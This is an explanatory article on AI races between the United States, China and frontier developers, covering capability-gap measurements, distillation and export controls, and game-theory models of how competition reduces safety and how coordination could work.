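# AI races between states: lost safety, asymmetric deployment and the proposals for international coordination

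## Who is competing, and for what

An AI race is a competition between states, or between companies, to build or use advanced artificial intelligence before others do. The United States and China compete for economic and military advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers, investment and staff, and dozens of Chinese developers compete with them and with each other. Specialists have no single definition of an AI race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, lets each contributor use the word "race" in their own way and cites a separate article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

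Ordinary competition becomes a race when there is a prize for being first and the harm from haste falls partly on others. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs another month of testing. The one that skips the month wins the customers. If its model then helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears most of the loss. A developer that had to bear the whole loss would have more reason to wait. Race dynamics are the resulting pressure on each competitor to move faster or take more risk because others may get there first.

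Companies compete mostly for commercial gain, but what states stand to win is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) attributes much of the rivalry to the belief that a country could go on to dominate the world if it were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The political scientist James Fearon, in the RAND collection, doubts that the prize is so large, because even a state with a great lead in AI could not safely invade a rival armed with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so they can start a race for a prize that does not exist. It is also unclear whether the United States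 and China want the same thing. Rendall and his co-authors think China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The same three authors identify three dangers in such a race: a rival may overtake the leader, the contest may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the systems it builds. Losing control is the extreme case of harm that falls on others, because no country could confine the damage to its own territory.

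Studies of races often use two terms from game theory, payoff and equilibrium. A payoff is the value a competitor places on an outcome, counting everything it cares about, from profit and security to the risk of disaster. Two governments facing the same rival can have different payoffs if one would gladly share a safe technology and the other wants above all to win. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each competitor, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. For example, two developers may both skip testing because neither would gain by being the only one to test, even though both would prefer that they had both tested.

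### Models, compute and kinds of use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build these models with compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which analysts measure in chips or arithmetic operations. More compute generally improves performance, though at a very uneven rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. The two models scored 147 and 145 on Epoch's capability index. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, so the hundredfold difference in compute is a rough figure.

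Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Publishers of open-weight models give up the power to cut users off, which developers of closed models retain by keeping the parameters on their own servers and selling access. Users can adapt an open-weight model to their needs and remove its guardrails, as Semafor noted in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

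Developers and governments use models in four ways. Public release makes a model available to anyone, as a service or as downloadable weights. Limited release makes it available only to chosen organisations. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of an unreleased model, for instance to write the code for its successor. Military use means armed forces using a model to plan, conduct cyber operations or choose targets. These uses can overlap, and outsiders see little of the last two.

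Asymmetric deployment occurs when one state or its firms use an AI capability that others lack, have chosen not to use, or may use only under stricter rules. In June 2026, for example, the US government allowed only its own citizens to use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Beijing company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights one day after the US restriction. A foreign hospital or bank could then download the Chinese model but was not allowed to use the two American ones.

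### What each party holds

The United States has the leading AI developers and the leading designers of AI chips, above all Nvidia. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* Chinese state funds make the true ratio smaller, but it is hard to establish by how much.

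China's strengths are its many capable AI developers and its industrial base. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. The Chinese group includes Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the retail and cloud company Alibaba, all of which have published open-weight models. China also has the industry to use these models, having installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. However, Chinese developers lack a secure supply of the best chips because US export controls restrict what they can buy.

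The European Union has few developers near the frontier. France's Mistral is the best known, and its Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 143. The EU's influence comes instead from its market, which no large developer wants to lose, its binding rules for AI (the AI Act), and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

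Other Asian states supply much of the rest. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make the fast memory they use, and Japanese firms provide silicon wafers and specialised chemicals. An Nvidia processor designed in California therefore depends on several governments that have no frontier developer of their own. Singapore and India have a smaller part in the supply chain and focus more on convening talks and adopting AI. Singapore brought researchers from rival countries together in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

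### How far behind the United States China is

The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the next competitor, in performance or in months. As of July 2026, the best measurement put China about six months behind. It appears in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software, science and mathematics. It tested American models on the same benchmarks, with their outer layer of safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. It then combined these and older results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A 400-point lead on the resulting scale means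 ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber operations alone, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a gap of four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently found the same four-month gap using 70 of its own cyber tasks. In 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind. Developers in the US and China have released newer models since July, so the six-month gap may have changed.

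Other estimates of the gap range from near parity to eight months, mostly because the estimators measured different things, often in different units. According to Business Today (2026), the AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) explains that this figure is based on scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage lead means little. At a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is some 40 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 56% of head-to-head votes. Bloomberg Intelligence, using different rankings, put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's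 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. None of these percentages converts into months. In March, a SPAR research project, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), measured the gap in three ways and got answers from 1.4% to 6.8%.

The choice of test matters as much. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, because strong models now answer nearly all of them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Public problems are much more likely than private ones to leak into training data. Developers also tend to report higher scores than outside testers find. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. SPAR found that self-reported scores exceeded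 verified ones by five percentage points on average, with no significant difference between Chinese and American developers.

A single model can be ahead in one field and far behind in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding when it appeared in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested it on exploiting 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second result matters more to a government worried about cyberattack.

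Even an estimate in months depends on how the gap is measured. Models come out at intervals, so the lagging model rarely performs exactly as well as an earlier leading one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 notes that it can be matched to the nearest leading model above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth curve through all the leading models, and prefers the curve. The estimate also depends on which lagging model is chosen. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, and the shorter gap in July reflects a different company's model. Epoch AI's average for China over 2023 to 2025 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its more recent figure of four months compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and newspapers easily mistake it for the gap between the United States and China.

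All these comparisons leave out models that developers use only internally, so the actual gap between the two countries' firms could be wider or narrower than six months.

### How races between firms and between states feed each other

Firms and states compete in separate AI races, but each race intensifies the other. A firm that loses may run out of money, while a state that falls behind still has its army, market and laws, and can use them to subsidise its own developers or obstruct foreign ones.

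By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had been strengthening their defences against distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers, which lets a rival catch up cheaply. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed insiders who say these defences helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. On 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The article reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.ai meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, whose design the company says lets it match models three to four times its size.

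Chip controls also strengthen the motive for distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that Chinese organisations are using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset the controls. American firms have responded by tightening their defences, and federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies by name. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think distillation only partly explains the narrowing gap, and that the labs' own efficiency gains also contribute.

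Firms also put pressure on states. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also benefit Meta. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers so that the United States can win. The American and Chinese governments have both voiced concern about the risks but kept racing, the Associated Press reported in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026).

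The link between the two races affects whether American firms could slow down without losing their lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change under pacing, which means slowing AI progress to a speed that safety work can match. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the homegrown part is large, a six-month lead gives American firms roughly six months to be cautious. If much of China's progress comes from copying American models, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, and the lead would last longer.

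## Estimating how much safety a race removes

A lead gives a developer time to spend on safety, but if the developer slows down too much, a follower can cut corners and overtake it. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this problem. The models cannot forecast an AI disaster, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them, but they help researchers work out which facts about a race matter and whether a given policy would make the competitors more or less careful.

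### How much safety a lead can buy

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

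A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e): the chance that the leader's AI works, times what that outcome is worth to the follower. To win instead, the follower must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with that probability, so its expected payoff would also be just below s − Δ. Undercutting pays when

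s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

As in the paper's formula, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or higher. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Safety rises because the follower has less to gain from stopping the leader, whose capability is unchanged.

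The gap in this formula, Δ, is the lead as a fraction of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, since dropping them all raises its score by exactly 1. With the six-month American lead that CAISI measured in July, the gap is 0.5 if full precautions would delay a developer by 12 months, and 0.2 if they would delay it by 30. A lead in months is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of that delay.

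Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. With μ = 2, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, their formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five. The exception is when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

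Knowing a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, although Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their conclusion holds for two teams with enmity of 1 and μ = 2, where the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. But at enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but governments cannot choose it, since developers know a good deal about their own systems.

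### When a laggard deploys early

In the model above, teams choose once, and close races are more dangerous if capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time and finds that a follower can be most dangerous while it is still behind.

Two states gain knowledge of a technology in three steps, at random intervals. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a version one step below that. The most powerful version causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and the weaker one with a lower probability, δ₁. A state that reaches the third step has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a shared disaster −1. These are Armstrong's payoffs with one subtracted from each.

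A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows what drives the result. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −e. If it deploys its inferior technology now, it ends the race with probability p, either by winning or by causing a disaster. Otherwise nothing happens and it loses anyway. Deploying is then worth −δ₀ − e(1 − p), which is better than −e when

e × p > δ₀.

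So the laggard gambles if it hates losing and its weaker technology has a real chance of working. In the full model, the laggard may also catch up, and the leader adjusts to what the laggard might do. This changes the threshold, but the laggard's decision still depends on enmity multiplied by p, which Stafford and his co-authors call low-tech performance.

If that product is high, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up, because it can then field the same capability at the lower risk δ₁. If the product is moderate, the laggard stays out of the race while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A policy that holds a rival back could therefore either keep it out of the race or lead it to take a greater risk. Stafford and colleagues warn against simply trying to widen or narrow gaps, and think reducing enmity may be better.

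They also find that a safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and p is 0.5. The simplified rule puts the laggard's threshold at a disaster risk of 15% per deployment, and the full model puts it at about 17%. Above 20%, the leader also waits, and the two states deploy only a cautious version if they draw level. If engineers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, both states switch to deploying it immediately. With the paper's values for the other inputs, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4% to about 17%.

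This is risk compensation: people take more risks when each risk becomes smaller. The effect ends once both states deploy at full power regardless, and from then on every further improvement in safety is a gain. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance in weapons technology until it has grown into a large one. To follow that advice, researchers would need to know whether the rivals have reached that point, which they cannot learn from the model.

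### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

A team with a small lead does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to Armstrong's model. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better-placed state always wins, as Armstrong assumed.

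Decisive races, in which a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning, are usually more dangerous because they give a state more reason to give up safety for that lead. The three authors use the atomic bomb as an example. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would require. American spending then rose steeply, and the share that went to safety began to fall.

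Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, which makes the race safer, but two states that learn they are close both cut safety to get ahead. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The difference does not keep growing as m rises, however. Armstrong's formulas, which describe the limit of perfect decisiveness, give 49% for these values whether capabilities are public or private.

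In the 1950s, a mistaken belief sped up the missile race. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that he had treated as a low priority. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and they provide much more evidence about how fast governments built things than about how much safety they gave up.

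Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes their model more relevant to AI, because a developer that never takes the lead can still lose control of a system or release a dangerous one. When the loser's precautions also affect the risk, each state gets less benefit from its own precautions and cuts them. With enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its capability, both choose a safety level 45% lower when winner and loser affect the risk equally than when only the winner does.

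### Pacing behind a safety threshold

In the models so far, competitors never agree to hold back and never respond when a rival holds back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government forcing them. They think the same reasoning may apply to the United States and China.

Each developer chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard, and would permanently end both developers' profits. Pacing means staying at the threshold by moving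 at speed g.

A developer's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both profit when both advance. The developers discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.25 a year, the net growth benefit (α − β) is 0.2, g is 0.5, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Both developers start at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, and each developer's total expected discounted profit is 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + λ). If both pace, profits grow at only 0.1 a year, but there is no hazard, so the total for each is 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.67.

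| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05 a year, racing forever is certain to end in disaster, after 20 years on average. The developers race anyway because they discount the distant future and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the harm to everyone else.

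The last column of the table depends on α and β separately and assumes α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh derive a lower cutoff for the hazard, (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 here, and an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.2.

Both cutoffs compare what a developer gives up by slowing from full speed to g with the hazard it avoids. If both developers slow down, each loses growth from its own capability but gains because its rival also advances more slowly, for a net loss of 0.1 a year. A developer that slows down alone doesn't get that gain and loses 0.2 a year. At a hazard of 0.15, slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if both developers do it.

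In this model, a better joint payoff therefore makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Pacing becomes an equilibrium once it is worth more than racing to both developers, provided that each can immediately see what the other does. They can sustain it if each paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has raced. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 0.2. If each developer expects the other to race, both race and end up with 5 instead of 6.67. They face a trust dilemma, in which doubt about the other side is enough to make both race even though both would prefer to pace.

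The starting point also matters, because if the leading models are already above the threshold, developers must pause until safety research catches up, and they face the hazard while they wait. At a hazard of 0.15, two developers that are level with each other would accept a wait of up to about 1.3 years, but would prefer to race if the wait would be longer. This is an argument for agreeing on restraint before capabilities get far ahead of safety work.

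Safety research can help or hurt, depending on what it changes. If it makes the threshold rise faster, with g at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1. A hazard of 0.15 is then in the region where only pacing survives, because developers give up less by slowing down. If research instead makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, and the hazard falls from 0.15 to 0.08, racing is worth 7.69, more than pacing, so developers stop holding back. This is the same risk compensation that Stafford and his co-authors found.

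### Why hidden models weaken restraint

Developers do not immediately see each other's internal models. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag of L years between building a model and deploying it, which is when the rival first sees it. A developer that secretly starts racing therefore has L years before its rival can react, and builds a lead of (1 − g)L in that time. It never loses this lead, because both then race at the same speed.

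With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, secretly racing is worth 10 − 5e^(−0.1L), where L is the lag in years. That is 5 with no lag, 5.48 with a lag of one year and 6.97 with a lag of five years. Pacing is worth 6.67, so it remains the better choice as long as the lag is no more than about four years.

The four-year limit is very sensitive to the hazard. At a hazard of 0.11, pacing still beats racing, but the longest tolerable lag is only about eight months. Above the upper cutoff of 0.2, pacing can be sustained with any lag, and below 0.1 it can't be sustained even with no lag. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when developers think the danger is barely high enough to justify slowing down.

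The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI model earns no profit and creates no risk until its developer deploys it. In practice, a developer can use a hidden model internally to extend its secret lead faster, and that model can cause harm before any rival knows it exists. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress.

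Shorter lags do not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a similar race in which a developer that stops can never restart. If each developer is slow to notice that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain. But when developers have some doubt that their rival is rational, moderately faster detection can make things worse, because each then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Only much faster detection makes an early stop sustainable again.

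These results seem to conflict with the finding that public capabilities can be dangerous in a decisive race, but the models differ in what competitors can do with the information. In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, states choose their safety level once, so a state that finds its rival close behind can respond only by choosing less safety. Where developers can change speed at any time, a developer that can see its rival can also punish it for racing, and that threat keeps both slow. Governments without an agreement may therefore have reason to keep their capabilities private, but once they have agreed to hold back, each needs to see whether the other is doing so.

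### Putting a number on the loss

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much safety a race between three American developers removes. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use to make models more capable. Moving slower gives safety research more time, but also prolongs exposure to models that already exist.

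When the three race, each spends 50% of its compute on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%. On these figures, racing adds 69 percentage points of risk.

That number depends heavily on its inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend exactly 50%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the race accounts for 21 percentage points. The rule would also nearly halt capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of compute. If the rule may delay progress by at most 12 months, it can lower the chance of catastrophe in the 75% scenario only to 47%.

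Gan's comparisons between policies may be more useful than the totals. If one developer alone slows to the agreed level, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get from a common rule. If safety research becomes more productive, developers race faster and lose between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Gan also finds that the risk would be 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five, which agrees with Armstrong's result that more teams usually raise the risk.

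### What the models leave out and what a government could measure

None of the four main models lets a follower copy the leader. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. draw each competitor's capability independently, in Stafford's model states learn independently, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a developer advances only through its own work. In practice, followers can copy the leader through distillation and espionage. A follower that relies on copying may slow down when the leader does, so the models may overstate how much of its lead a leader loses by slowing down.

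The models also treat each competitor as a single rational decision-maker. A real government has to manage several rival companies, and its leaders may misjudge the technology. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with frontier language models in a repeated AI race game and found that people's choices varied more, while the language models followed more extreme policies. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's decisions could therefore predict them wrongly.

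Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows where the safety threshold is and that it rises at a fixed speed whatever the developers do. In reality developers disagree about which capabilities are safe, and they can choose to spend more on safety research. No model includes sabotage or a war over who gets ahead.

Modellers also disagree about whether the size of a possible disaster restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which it does not. The harm from a disaster enters every player's payoff in the same way, and a player cannot reduce its own exposure by waiting, so the harm cancels out when it decides whether to wait or deploy. In the other models, a competitor's caution lowers the chance of disaster, so the size of the disaster affects its choice. Governments that believe their own restraint makes no difference will behave like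 the players in the 2025 model, even if they are wrong.

The lag between building and deploying an AI system is among the easiest quantities in these models to measure. Developers know when they first used a system internally and when they released it, and a government could require them to report both dates. A government can also count the serious competitors and, with access to company records, find out how much compute goes to capability and safety research. Testing bodies already estimate the capability gap in months. To use that estimate in Armstrong's formula, a government would also need to know how many months precautions delay its developers. Developers could estimate the delay from their own testing schedules, although they have an interest in exaggerating it.

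Enmity and decisiveness are much harder to measure. A government has some idea of how bad it would consider a rival's safe victory, but it can only guess how the rival would view the reverse. Emery-Xu and his co-authors accept that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggest looking at how quickly and confidently each side expects to make progress. Statements of these expectations are weak evidence, because companies and officials also use them to raise money or win support.

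The hazard matters most and is the least certain. Gan cites figures of 75% for a takeoff at full speed with almost no safety effort, 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These figures describe different events over different periods, so one cannot simply average them or convert them into an annual rate. Yet in the worked example above, raising the annual hazard from 0.05 to 0.15 turns a race that neither developer wants to leave into one that both would prefer to end.

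## Telling a forced race from a lack of trust

Two governments may race because each wants to be ahead whatever the other does, or because each would prefer that both hold back but doubts that the other will. These races look the same from outside but need different remedies. Governments that want to be ahead regardless will slow down only if penalties or rewards change what they gain by racing, while governments that lack trust may need only good evidence of what the other is doing.

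Game theorists call the forced race a prisoner's dilemma. The lack of trust is the trust dilemma described in the previous section. It is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state in each game, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| The state's choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Trust dilemma: rival holds back | Trust dilemma: rival races |
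|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The games differ only in whether racing alone is better or worse than joint restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. In the trust dilemma, a state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back.

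If the rival holds back with probability q, then in the trust dilemma holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one-third. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3q and racing is worth 5q + (1 − q), which is always more, so a state would race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back.

### Where the payoffs come from

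*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model in which either game can arise. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. At equal pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

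Accelerating alone therefore brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, and the model's payoffs imply that holding back is worthwhile once

q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 1.2. With a cost of 3, each country needs to think its rival is at least 40% likely to hold back. A cost of 12 lowers that threshold to 10%. With a cost of 1, the formula gives 120%, so no amount of trust is enough. A promise to share the benefits of AI with whoever comes second would also lower the threshold, by shrinking the difference between A and B.

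Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge requires that each government fears a catastrophe, knows that the other fears it too, and knows that the other knows this. The model cannot test this conclusion because it gives both countries the same information and beliefs from the start. But the conclusion seems plausible given the formula, because a government can estimate q only by judging how large its rival thinks c is.

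The model also makes unilateral restraint look pointless, because once one country accelerates, both face the full danger even if the other holds back. The RAND team acknowledges that if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, restraint would have some value even without trust.

In a version of the model with repeated rounds, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the countries then have more to lose from a long period of racing each other. A government that expects AGI next year has less reason to worry about retaliation the year after.

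### Whether winning would be worth it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. That case assumes the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what would happen to a state that acted on them.

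The United States would risk a war with China before it won the race. A decisive advantage would have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, so if China saw it coming, it would have reason to attack the data centres first. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

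A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI system. Its lead would be decisive only if capabilities improved too fast for rivals to keep up, and methods of control are most likely to fail when improvement is that fast. Even if the state kept control, the few people running the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect.

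Katzke and Futerman represent the result as a trust dilemma, with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. However, one of their own examples favors racing. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build, and would wait only if it thought China was more than 90% likely to hold back. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which would make building less attractive, but the gap between 11% and 90% shows how much the decision depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

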